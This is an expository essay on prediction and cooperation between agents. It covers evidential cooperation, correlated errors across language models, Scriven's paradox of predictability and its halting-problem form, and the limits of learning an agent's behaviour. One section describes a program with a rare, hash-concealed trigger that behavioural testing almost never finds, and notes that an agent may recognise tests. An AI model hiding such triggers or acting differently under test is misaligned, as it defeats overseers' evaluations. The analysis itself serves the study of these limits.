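Oesterheld is mainly interested in agents too far away for anyone to study. If the universe is as large as Tegmark thinks, it probably contains many agents who reason about such problems in similar ways but want different things. An agent who cares only about reducing suffering may live where little suffering is left, while one who cares only about art may live where there is plenty of great art and much suffering. Each could do a great deal for the other's values while giving up little of what she values herself, though they can never communicate. Researchers call such cooperation *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. An agent takes part because her own helpfulness is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are being helpful too.

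Even a very weak similarity can make cooperating better if there are enough agents. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, a cooperator gives every other player $2, and a defector keeps $5 for herself. Her choice depends on how much more likely each other player is to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects. With 19 other players, cooperating is better when this gap exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a billion others, a gap of 0.00000025 percentage points is enough. Under Hofstadter's own payoffs, the threshold stays at 3/7 however many opponents there are, because defecting pays more against each one separately.

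Oesterheld uses a hypothetical figure for how much more often related agents decide alike. He supposes that 99.99% of agents are unrelated to us in the relevant way, and that our cooperation makes each of the others one percentage point more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion others, that means 10 million more cooperators, but nobody has observed the one-point increase that this result depends on. The effect could also be negative for some agents, if they tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks such agents are rare. He adds that negative relationships can't be both strong and widespread, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

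Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the problem as bargaining between groups with different values. He divides agents into cooperators, who all use an equivalent decision procedure, and everyone else, whose choices are independent of the cooperators' choices. A cooperator can therefore ignore everyone else, so the chance that an agent is a cooperator serves as *s*. That chance may differ between agents who share her values and agents who don't.

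For example, suppose an agent shares her values with half of all agents, and the other half share different values. Each agent who compromises does 1 unit less good for his own values and 3 units more for the other group's. Her compromise is evidence that the cooperators in both groups compromise. She gains 3 units from each cooperator in the other group but loses 1 from each in her own. If 90% of her own group are cooperators, she gains overall only if more than 30% of the other group are. In a very large universe, dividing both percentages by a thousand would not change whether she gains, since that depends only on their ratio.

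DiGiovanni (2025) objects on this point in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with the choices of those who share their values than with anyone else's. If the correlation with everyone else is very low by comparison, an agent who cooperates mostly gets evidence that agents who share her values are also giving things away.

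Treutlein's mathematics can't determine how large these correlations are. He looks for *dependency equilibria*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn for sets of beliefs in which every player does as well as possible, given what each act would indicate about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one of them. If the players' choices are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own act, so both prisoners defect. Treutlein also proves that any definite plan that gives everyone at least as much as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium under *some* set of beliefs, but players need a reason besides this proof to hold those beliefs.

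### Can anyone be right about a correlation?

It isn't clear what would make such a belief correct. Imagine two researchers who accept evidential decision theory and must decide together whether to help a distant stranger. One thinks the stranger will help them with probability 0.9 if they help and 0.3 if they don't. The other thinks the probability is 0.6 either way. If they help, they can no longer check the 0.3, because it applied only if they didn't. If the stranger is beyond the observable universe, they can't check the 0.9 either.

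Oesterheld quotes Yudkowsky making a similar point about decision theories in general. If someone cooperates with an exact copy and both do well, a causal theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that the person would have done better by defecting. No experiment can show what would have followed from an act nobody performed. Counting matches doesn't help much either, because two copies of a program that always cooperates will match in every round, but their choices never vary, so a statistician will find no correlation between them. The correlation that matters to an evidential agent exists only while she is unsure what the program will do.

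The two researchers could test the methods behind their estimates by using each to predict the choices of other agents they can observe, then trust the one with the better record. This assumes that a method that works for nearby agents will work for distant ones. It could also fail because the information needed for a good estimate may reveal what the stranger will actually do, and then the researchers' own choice is no longer evidence about the stranger's.

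Oesterheld suspects that no simple rule gives the right correlations between agents' decisions, though he thinks there is a correct way to work them out and that people's intuitions about them are often good. For example, someone who sees a friend bandage a wounded right arm knows that another friend with a wounded left arm will bandage the left one. She understands why the first friend chose that arm, so she knows which features of the act to expect again.

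Disagreement about *s* can also reduce it. If one twin estimates *s* at 50% and the other at 40%, the first cooperates and the second defects. Both calculate correctly from the same payoffs, but their choices differ because they disagree about how likely they are to match.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure agreement between computer programs on a much larger scale. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models from many companies on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Two models that both answer a question correctly will necessarily agree, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

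| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

A common origin accounts for some of this. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and sharing a basic design added another 8 points. On the Stanford questions, coming from the same company added only 2 points, and accuracy made a bigger difference. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13 points, which means that better models make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

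Two language models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,000 questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Such high agreement is hard to explain without a common source, so an observer may be able to detect an unannounced shared origin.

The questions can lead models to the same wrong answer even if the models share no rule, so these figures don't determine *s*. If two models used the same rule with probability *s* and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, 60% agreement on the Stanford questions would give an *s* of 40%, and 42% on the others would give about 34%. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose each question has one trap, and every model that gets it wrong falls into the trap three times out of four, independently of the others. Two such models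 will give the same answer on 59% of the questions they both get wrong, although *s* is zero. Someone who knew where the traps were would learn nothing about one model's answer from the other's.

The same doubt arises about choices. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants who got none may have been so unsuitable that any sensible procedure would have rejected them, so the researchers also compared the models' ratings of résumés with ratings by people. The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction. This is better evidence that the models share something, but if the human rater misjudged an applicant, every model that judged correctly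 would seem to make the same error.

Language models may also agree on tasks where people don't. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. Soares expected that he and Carlsmith would fail to match if asked for a funny picture. Two language models might be more likely to match, even if they came from different companies.

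None of these measurements shows how two models would behave in a prisoner's dilemma. The bookseller's two programs agreed on every whole-dollar offer but disagreed at $3.50, and two models that share thousands of wrong answers could likewise disagree about whether to cooperate. Models with a common origin could also disagree, because later training can change the relevant fragment. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that one language model became more favourable to causal decision theory after its trainers rewarded it for its results in such games. A copy saved before that training would share almost everything with the later model, but the two might choose differently when playing each other. Testing this would require giving both models the dilemma, then varying the payoffs and wording to see whether their answers change together.

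## Can an agent defeat every prediction of what it will do?

None of the agents discussed so far has tried to stop others from matching it. But a bookseller who learns that a customer expects her to accept $4 can turn the offer down just to prove him wrong. If she could always do this, it seems nobody could predict her reliably, however much they knew about her. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability and have argued since the 1960s about what it proves.

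### Scriven's argument

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven began with predictions that fail because people find out about them. An insurer turns down a driver with a bad record. Nobody tells the driver the prediction, but he infers from the refusal that the insurer expects him to have another accident, so he takes more care. Scriven thought that a person could also work out a prediction nobody had acted on, if she knew everything the predictor knew.

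His argument has three conditions. The chooser has at least two options and picks the one she expects to be best for her. She wants to prove the predictor wrong, and cares about this more than any other difference between the options. She knows what information the predictor has about her, and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing.

Suppose accepting an offer is worth $3 more to the bookseller than refusing it, and surprising the predictor is worth $5 to her. If he expects her to accept, she gains $2 more by refusing. If he expects her to refuse, she gains $8 more by accepting. But if surprising him were worth only $1, she would accept the offer no matter what he expected, and he could easily predict her.

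Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that she will accept. She has the same information, so she works out that he expects her to accept, and she refuses, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies if his information implies that she will refuse. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either something false or nothing about her choice, so the predictor can't rationally reach a correct prediction.

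Scriven argued that even a third person who watches both the agent and her predictor can't predict everything she does if she also wants to prove him wrong and knows what he knows. But she can be sure of defying all her predictors only if there are fewer of them than she has options. If she can only accept or refuse, and one person expects her to accept while another expects her to refuse, one of them will be right.

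Critics objected that someone who knew all about an agent would make a prediction the agent couldn't defy. Scriven proposed an experiment to answer them. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching the one an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied an announcement that an all-knowing predictor would have made.

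### Enough time to finish

A year after Scriven's paper, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the predictor's failure is interesting only if he had everything he needed, including enough time to calculate. The bookseller needs enough time too, because she has to repeat his calculation. But his calculation must cover everything she does before she chooses, which includes repeating his calculation. So if either of them has time to calculate more, the other has to calculate more too.

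Suppose neither the predictor nor the agent can find the result of the other's calculation in fewer steps than the other took. If the agent can do a million steps, the predictor needs more than a million. If he has two million, he finishes and predicts her correctly, because she can't repeat his work in time. If she has three million to his two million, he can't finish and can only guess. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts gives both of them enough steps. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it.

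They thought the premise was easy to accept by accident. Any predictor would fail against some chooser who could calculate for longer, and any chooser with limited time would fail against some predictor who could calculate for longer. It doesn't follow that both could have enough time against each other. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no two numbers are each larger than the other. The bookseller can't get around this by refusing to choose until she has finished calculating, because an equally patient predictor would also refuse to stop, and neither would ever finish.

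Noticing that an agent is contrary and reversing his answer doesn't help the predictor if she has time to repeat his calculation. The reversal is part of that calculation, so she will defy whatever answer he reaches last.

Their reply refutes Scriven's main claim without assuming that neither side can take a shortcut. If two deterministic programs, a predictor and a chooser, both had enough time, the predictor would correctly state what the chooser was going to do and the chooser would do something else, which is a contradiction. So they can't both have enough time, however cleverly they calculate. The two programs and their inputs still determine what the chooser does, and anyone who later runs both to the end will see it. Scriven was therefore wrong that the information can't imply what the chooser will do.

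He keeps the weaker result that for any predictor, there is some possible chooser whom that predictor can't predict. Lewis and Richardson accept this, but they deny that there is some possible chooser whom nobody could predict.

### When the agent hears the prediction

Who can calculate for longer matters only if the chooser has to work out the prediction herself. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, distinguishes Scriven's case from one in which the predictor has to reveal its answer. She imagines a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red if told it will flash green, and green if told it will flash red. A beginner could program this box, which needs neither free will nor randomness. If a predictor must tell the box its prediction, the prediction will be wrong, however much time and knowledge the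 predictor has.

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* recounts a debate about why the prediction fails. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers argued in 2010 that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the same physical world as the agent, the prediction reaches the agent, and the agent acts against it. An observer outside that world, who affected nothing in it, could predict the agent without difficulty. Suppose the predictor inside can find no answer that would come true, and says "green" because it has to say something. The observer can work out that the predictor will say "green" and that the box will then flash red.

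The predictor inside the box can work this out too. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens explains that it can store the correct prediction in its memory but can't reveal it without making it false. It knows that the box will flash red only because the predictor is about to say "green". *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) even denies that the paradox has any implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. That seems right if the prediction may be kept from the box, but not if the predictor has to reveal it to the box.

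The philosopher Amanda Askell separates the assumptions in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). A machine predicts with 99% accuracy what people will do if they haven't seen its predictions. Bob is a rebel. If the machine gives at least a 50% chance that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if it gives less than 50%, he does. Then the researchers decide to show Bob the prediction. Askell says that three claims can't all be true:

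- Prediction: some process always accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- Rebellion: some process always does something other than what a prediction fed to it says.
- Co-implementation: the rebellious process successfully runs with the predictor's output as its input.

People give up different claims in different puzzles. If a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather, who is still a child, most people give up Rebellion and say that he must fail somehow. It is much harder to believe that something would always stop Bob from doing the opposite of what he reads on a screen. Giving up Co-implementation would mean that the machine breaks down or prints nonsense whenever the researchers try the experiment, and there is no independent reason to expect that. Askell thinks we could simply give up Prediction and accept that nobody can always predict what an agent will do, even with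 full information about him and even if he uses no randomness. This doesn't worry her much, because the failures occur where the prediction affects the thing being predicted.

Some predictions come true even though everyone hears them. Scriven discusses a result by the social scientist Herbert Simon, which shows that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct forecast if he knows how voters react to forecasts. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be 66% minus a tenth of the share the pollster forecasts. If he forecasts 60%, she gets 66% − 6% = 60%.

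This works because her share changes gradually with the forecast, whereas Scriven's counterexample has a sudden jump. Suppose 54% of voters support her, but supporters making up 10% of the electorate will desert her if a forecast says she will win. If the pollster forecasts more than 50%, she gets 44%. If he forecasts 50% or less, she gets 54%, so no forecast is correct. But if only 2% of the electorate would desert her, he could correctly forecast 52%. Bob's rule has a jump at 50%, which is why every number the machine shows him is misleading. If he tossed a fair coin whenever he saw "50%", that prediction would be accurate.

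### The halting problem

Victor Gijsbers, whose 2023 paper Takács also describes, disagrees with Rummens and Cuypers about the outside observer. If the observer predicts by a method that an agent inside the world can also run, the agent can find out what the observer will predict and do the opposite. Gijsbers traces the paradox to the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a program finishes. Turing's proof that no method solves it for every program can be told as a story about an agent.

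Suppose someone has a universal predictor. It reads any agent's program text and input, and always correctly predicts whether the agent accepts, refuses or never decides. A programmer then writes an agent called Contrary that contains the predictor. Contrary reads an agent's program text and uses the predictor to determine what that agent does when given its own text as input. If the prediction is "accepts", Contrary refuses. Otherwise, it accepts. Now the programmer gives Contrary its own text.

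| Predictor's answer about Contrary | What Contrary does |
|---|---|
| It accepts | It refuses |
| It refuses | It accepts |
| It never decides | It accepts |

Every answer the predictor could give is wrong, so there can't be a universal predictor. *Undecidability everywhere?* gives a similar proof, in which an agent passes its own code to a subroutine called PREDICT. In the usual version, the predictor predicts only whether a program will finish, and the contrary program runs forever if it is predicted to finish. *Physical unknowables* extends the conclusion to deterministic physical systems that can run arbitrary programs. No general method can forecast what all such systems will do.

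The programmer had to build Contrary out of the predictor it was going to defeat. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) similarly shows how to construct, for any fixed predictor, an experiment whose result that predictor gets wrong. Others may still be able to predict the result. Suppose a fallible predictor says that Contrary accepts. Contrary refuses, and anyone who has watched this once can predict that it will refuse again under the same conditions. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd adapts a saying of Abraham Lincoln's to argue that one can predict some agents' decisions all the time and all agents' decisions some of the time, but not all decisions all the time.

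Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but considers it artificial, and he denies that the halting problem underlies every case of the paradox. Ismael's box supports that denial. It has two possible inputs and always flashes a light, so it is certain to finish. The box and Contrary both do the opposite of a prediction, but only Contrary has to calculate the prediction.

A deadline removes the problem of agents that never decide, as it did for the bookseller who promised a reply within a second. A predictor with a copy of her program can run it until the deadline. But Lloyd proves that any method that works for every agent with such a deadline must sometimes take longer than the agent does. Otherwise, a programmer could build a new Contrary that ran the method and did the opposite of what it predicted, all before Contrary's own deadline.

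A predictor may not need much longer than the agent to work out what the agent will do. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will and physics, Aaronson says that any program that takes *n*^2 steps can be simulated in about *n*^2.0001 steps. If *n* is 1,000, that is roughly 1,000,700 steps instead of a million, ignoring fixed overheads. So if a software agent takes an hour to decide, a predictor with the agent's program and inputs and a computer twice as fast could know the decision in little more than half an hour.

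Lloyd also draws the stronger conclusion that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. His proof doesn't establish this, because it is about methods that work for every agent. If the bookseller's program counts to a billion and then accepts any offer of at least $4, someone who reads the program can predict its response without doing the counting. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Free agency and determinism*, suspect that such shortcuts are rare. They conjecture that a machine that can reproduce every program's output must use some form of step-by-step simulation for most programs. They tried several ways of making this precise but couldn't settle it. Even if they are right, someone who studies only one agent doesn't need a machine that works for every program.

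### The diagonal step

An agent called Contrary finds out what has been predicted of it and does something else. Logicians call this a diagonal step. In a table with a row for every agent and a column for every agent's program text, each cell holds one agent's decision about one text. The cells on the diagonal hold each agent's decision about its own text. Contrary reverses these decisions, so it differs from every agent in the table on at least one text.

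Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that an agent can use the same step against ordinary predictors, which can't predict everybody, by simulating the predictor and doing something other than what it predicts. A predictor that reasons correctly will then fail to reach any prediction, rather than make a false one.

To take this step, the agent must know how the predictor works and what information it has, and must have enough computing power to run it. One bookseller's computer might manage this against a competitor's pricing program if it had the program and its data. It couldn't do so against a regular customer without a model of how he forms his expectations. A person working with pencil and paper couldn't do it against Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The agent must also be able to calculate for longer than the predictor,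 as Lewis and Richardson's argument requires.

An agent that simulates the wrong predictor may become easy to predict. Suppose the bookseller thinks that a customer knows only that she accepted his last five offers. She concludes that he expects her to accept again, so she refuses. But he also knows that she likes to surprise people and that she underestimates him, so he expected her to refuse. Scriven allowed for this case. A contrary person is predictable if she is wrong about what the predictor knows, the knowledge she attributes to him implies a definite prediction, and he knows enough to foresee how she will respond to that prediction.

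Nesov also proposes that an agent use the diagonal step against itself, to avoid learning its own choice too early. The proposal concerns software agents that look for proofs of statements such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000", and then perform the act with the best proven result. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent is going to take both boxes, then "if I take one box, I get nothing" is true because it won't take one box. An agent that proved this statement first might take both boxes because of it, which would make the statement true, and the agent would lose the million even though it had proved nothing false.

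To prevent this, the agent first searches all proofs up to a certain length for one that shows it won't perform some act. If it finds one, it performs that act, which would make the proof's conclusion false. This can't happen if the agent's reasoning is sound, so the search guarantees that no such proof exists within that length.

The search must also go far enough to exclude the misleading statement. Suppose the agent can prove in at most *L* steps that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If it could also prove within *L* steps that taking one box yields nothing, it could combine the two proofs to show that it won't take one box, since it can't get both amounts. The combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2*L*, so searching slightly beyond 2*L* rules out the misleading statement. One of Nesov's readers noted that a longer search changes the agent's program, which might change *L*.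 Nesov agreed, and said that *L* must be an upper limit that holds despite the change.

An agent that hides its choice can still cooperate, according to Nesov, because the diagonal step needs to hide only *unconditional* predictions, such as "I will cooperate", and can leave *conditional* ones provable, such as "if I cooperate, the other player will cooperate". In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can prove that the other player will make the same choice can cooperate, as an evidential agent does with her twin, without having known beforehand that it would. Nesov hoped the same distinction would help an agent that can simulate a weaker predictor, but he left the proof as an open problem.

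### Tossing a coin

An agent that can't simulate a predictor can still make its choices harder to predict by tossing a coin. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The predictor wins $1 from the agent if the choices match and loses $1 to the agent if they don't. Suppose the agent chooses heads 70% of the time. A predictor who knows this but can't foresee individual choices will always choose heads and win an average of 40 cents per round. If the agent tosses a fair coin instead, this predictor wins half the time whatever she chooses, so the players break even on average.

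If the agent chooses heads with probability *p* and the predictor can't see the toss, her best possible accuracy is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is lowest when *p* is one half. This limit holds even if she knows everything else about the agent, including its plan to toss a coin. When *p* is one half, she is right in half the rounds, but her prediction gap is zero because she is as likely to expect heads when the agent chooses tails as when it chooses heads.

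If there are *n* equally likely options, the predictor's accuracy falls to 1/*n*, so an agent can protect itself by finding more options. Scriven imagines a country that has a 75% chance of defending one city if it puts all its missiles there. The defence works 37.5% of the time if the attacker chooses at random between two cities, and 15% of the time if it chooses among five.

Keeping the predictor's accuracy as low as possible isn't always best for the agent. Suppose it gets $3 for choosing heads when she expects tails, $1 for choosing tails when she expects heads, and nothing when she is right. If it tosses a fair coin, she can limit it to an average of 50 cents per round by always expecting heads. If it chooses heads only a quarter of the time, it averages 75 cents per round whatever she expects. She can now be right 75% of the time by always expecting tails, but the agent still earns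 more than the fair coin guaranteed.

An agent that can take the diagonal step always defeats the prediction, while one that flips a coin between two options does so only half the time. With ten options, random choice already defeats 90% of predictions, so simulating the predictor adds much less. But the coin doesn't support Scriven's thesis because, as Lewis and Richardson observe, it makes a person only as unpredictable as the coin.

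The coin must also be private. If the predictor sees how it lands before she makes her prediction, she is always right. Many programs take their "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value, so a predictor with both can produce the same numbers. People who try to be random without a coin usually do badly. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked users to press the G and H keys in any order they liked. It guessed each key from patterns in their earlier keystrokes, and was regularly right about 70% of the time. At matching pennies, such a program would win 40 cents per round on average, as much as it would win from someone who played heads with 70% probability each round.

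### Predictions in sealed envelopes

A predictor can keep her prediction secret and still prove later that she made it. Aaronson suggests that she put it in a sealed envelope, which the agent opens after choosing. She could also send the agent an encrypted prediction that she can't alter, and provide the key afterwards. Krumm and Müller imagine a computer in a locked safe that works out what a cook will make for breakfast. Scientists open the safe after he has eaten.

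None of the arguments above shows that such predictions must fail. Even Contrary fails to defeat a predictor whose program it doesn't contain and can't run. The arguments show only that some predictions can't be both correct and known to the agent in time.

In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box hides the prediction from the agent, as the envelope does. Suppose instead that both boxes were transparent, and an agent resolved to take both if it saw the million and only the empty box if it didn't. The predictor couldn't be right, because the agent would take two boxes if she expected it to take one, and one if she expected it to take two. But if the agent can't see whether the million is there or work out what she expects, it can't carry out this plan.

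A hidden prediction may still be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as missing information. Ismael argues that no predictor inside the world could know everything that might affect a later event, because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose a predictor must predict at 11:59 what an agent will do at noon. A flash of light that is 30 light-seconds away from both of them at 11:59 will reach the agent before noon and may change its choice, but no signal could have warned her of it by 11:59. But most choices don't depend on events like this, and a predictor only needs to be right often enough.

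A predictor may find it harder to use a prediction than to hide one, because acting on a prediction can reveal it. The insurer revealed its prediction by refusing to cover the driver, and in a war or a long negotiation, an opponent who keeps losing will suspect that someone can foresee his moves. Scriven advises a predictor who has secretly learned something useful about an opponent to wait until she can gain a great deal by using it, since she may not be able to use it twice.

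## How much can an observer learn by studying an agent?

A predictor who keeps her predictions secret may base them on records of the agent's past behavior, tests in situations she chooses, or the agent's full description, such as a program she can read and run. For example, a customer who watches other people make offers to the bookseller's computer has only records. If he can make offers himself and withdraw them afterwards, he can also test it. If he has the program, he can run it at home on any offer he likes.

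### Learning from past behaviour

Suppose an observer knows that a bookseller's procedure is one of 2^100 candidates (about 1.3 × 10^30). He would know this if he knew that some program shorter than 100 bits produces her decision table, because there are fewer than 2^100 such programs. He watches her decide in situations that arise independently from one source, such as the stream of customers through her door. He crosses out every candidate that disagrees with any of her decisions, then uses any remaining candidate to predict her.

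To work out how many observations he needs, call a candidate bad if it is wrong in more than 5% of situations. A bad candidate agrees with one random observation with a probability below 0.95, and with *m* of them with a probability below 0.95^*m*. There are at most 2^100 bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is less than 2^100 × 0.95^*m*. He wants this to be no more than 1%. Since 0.95^*m* is less than *e*^(−0.05*m*), it is enough that

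*m* ≥ (ln 2^100 + ln 100)/0.05 = (69.3 + 4.6)/0.05 ≈ 1,480.

After about 1,480 observations, he can be 99% confident that the candidate he picks will predict at least 95% of her decisions in situations drawn from the same source. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct".

Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 14 observations, because each observation is likely to eliminate many bad candidates at once. The number of observations he needs therefore grows only in proportion to the number of bits in the shortest program for her table. If that program had a million bits instead of 100, he would need about 14 million observations.

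The formula gives the number of observations needed but leaves out the computation needed to find a candidate that fits them. Checking 2^100 candidates at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, so an observer needs a faster method, and for many kinds of procedure nobody knows one. He must also be able to rule out most tables in advance. If a choice depends on 30 yes-or-no facts and he treats every possible table as a candidate, seeing the choice in one situation tells him nothing about the others, and the formula requires about 15 billion observations, although there are only about a billion situations.

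### One exception in a trillion

An observer who can predict an agent correctly in 95% of situations may still be wrong about the one that matters. Suppose a bookseller's program checks 40 yes-or-no details of each order, which makes 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, situations. It accepts any offer of at least $4, but gives the book away when the details match one particular pattern. An observer who tries a million random orders has less than one chance in a million of finding this pattern. If he tried one order per second for a century, his chance would be only about 0.3%.

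To any customer, this program looks the same as one without the exception. Someone with a copy that could handle a million orders per second could try every possible order in about two weeks. If each order had 100 details instead of 40, trying them all would take about 40 quadrillion years.

The learning bound still holds, since an observer who expects the program to follow the $4 rule is right in all but one of 1.1 trillion situations. But future situations may not come from the same source as past ones. The programmer knows the pattern and can send a friend to the shop with exactly that order. Exceptions can also arise unplanned. A clerk may have handled small sums honestly for 30 years without ever being alone with a million dollars, and most people have never faced a predictor with two boxes.

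The exception adds only about 40 bits to the program's description complexity, enough to specify the pattern. A million bits of habits that affect her decisions every day would be far easier to learn than those 40. So an observer's success depends more on how often each detail affects what he sees than on how much detail the procedure contains.

An observer can learn some procedures much faster if he chooses the tests. Suppose the bookseller accepts every offer at or above a secret minimum, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. Offering $512 first halves the possibilities whether she accepts or refuses, and he can find the minimum with ten offers. With random offers, the formula requires about 230 observations for 95% accuracy. But choosing the tests doesn't help him find an isolated exception, because each test that misses it rules out only one pattern. The bookseller may also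 recognize a test and behave differently.

An observer who has the full program can run it on any single order, including the exceptional one if he thinks of it. He may also see the pattern written in the text. But the programmer could have hidden the pattern by having the program scramble an order's 40 details with a formula that is easy to apply and hard to reverse, then compare the result with a stored number. The observer would see that the program might make an exception, but his quickest way of finding it might still be to try one pattern after another.

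### Complex agents and simple predictors

A single method that can predict every agent up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved this for programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess each digit before it appears. The digits could be an agent's yes-or-no decisions. Legg counted a predictor as successful if it eventually stopped making mistakes, and he allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

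Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a description complexity of up to *n* bits. The diagonal step is to write a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so the sequence must have a complexity of more than *n* bits. But the program that produces it consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the predictor must have a complexity of about *n* bits or more.

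Legg also constructed a predictor that is only slightly longer than this minimum. It stores the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce digits forever. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until that many have produced enough digits, then copies the next digit from one whose output matches the digits observed so far.

A sequence can be much more complex than a predictor that learns it. A million random binary digits followed by endless zeros have a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses zero will make no mistakes after the first million digits. Another short predictor can learn any sequence that repeats the same block, however long and irregular the block is. A bookseller with thousands of arbitrary habits might be baffling for a year and then easy to predict, if every year were the same.

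Legg found one short predictor that can learn any sequence produced by a program that, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to reach the *n*th digit. A computer that spends a minute on each decision meets this condition after a few dozen decisions. After seeing *n* digits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and uses the first one that matches those digits to predict the next. A program could make the predictor keep failing only by running it and doing the opposite, which would take longer than the condition allows. Lewis and Richardson's contest over who can calculate for longer has the same structure.

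Complexity alone therefore doesn't make an agent unpredictable. But Legg's guarantee has little practical use, because it doesn't limit how many mistakes the predictor makes before it starts predicting correctly. If an agent's shortest program has a million bits, his short predictor may not try that program until it has seen a million decisions, and by then it must run more than 2^1,000,000 programs at every step.

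Legg found a further obstacle to building very general predictors. Any consistent set of mathematical axioms has a complexity limit, and nobody can use the axioms to prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to a level of complexity above that limit. He estimated that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

Even a simple agent can be hard to predict for an observer with limited resources. In *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability*, Macleod, Pokrovskii and Rachinskii (2009) measure how well the best predictor in a given class does in the long run, and point out that the result depends on the class. A short program can produce the binary digits of π, so anyone who runs it will predict them perfectly. But a machine with a fixed amount of memory can't keep track of the calculation and will make mistakes.

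Two agents of equal complexity can also differ in predictability. Suppose one agent makes 1,000 decisions by tossing a coin for each, and another makes 2,000, tossing a coin for every second one and saying yes to the rest. Both records have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but an observer can expect to predict 50% of the first agent's decisions and 75% of the second agent's.

### When the setting changes

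The learning bound applies only while situations keep coming from the same source. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about an AI system's decisions after the setting changes. The paper assumes the system acts as if it had a model of what causes what, and chooses whatever has the best expected result under that model. It also assumes the system is "grounded", meaning that its model is right about the effects of every decision in the original setting. The observer sees the situations, decisions and results in the original setting, but not the model.

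A system is *weakly predictable* in the new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision. To rule out a decision, he must show that another is better under every model that fits his records. The system is *strongly predictable* if he can rule out all decisions but one.

In the main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two patients in five have a particular blood pressure, and the observer's records show how often each treatment works.

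| Treatment | Patients with this blood pressure | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works for 1 of 2 | Works for 1 of 3 |
| B | Works for 2 of 2 | Works for 1 of 3 |

B works for three patients in five and A for two, so the system prescribes B if it can't tell the patients apart. Then a hospital uses the system for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. The two patients who would have had that blood pressure anyway respond as before, but the records don't show how the other three would respond. The system's model might imply that A would work for all three and B for none. A would then work for four patients and B for two, so the system would switch to A. If its model implies the opposite, B would work for all five and A for one, so the system would keep prescribing B. Both models fit the records, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system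 would prescribe.

To rule out A, he would need to know that B at its worst is better than A at its best. Let *s* be the share of patients who already had the new blood pressure, and suppose that B works for a fraction *b* of them and A for a fraction *a*. At worst, B works for nobody else, and its overall success rate is *sb*. At best, A works for everybody else, and its rate is *sa* + 1 − *s*. The observer can rule out A only if

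*s*(*b* − *a*) > 1 − *s*.

In the example, *b* − *a* is one half, so *s* would have to be more than two thirds, but it is only 0.4. If half the patients or fewer already had the new blood pressure, the observer couldn't rule out either treatment even if B had cured all of them and A none. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, which also covers systems that use other facts about each patient.

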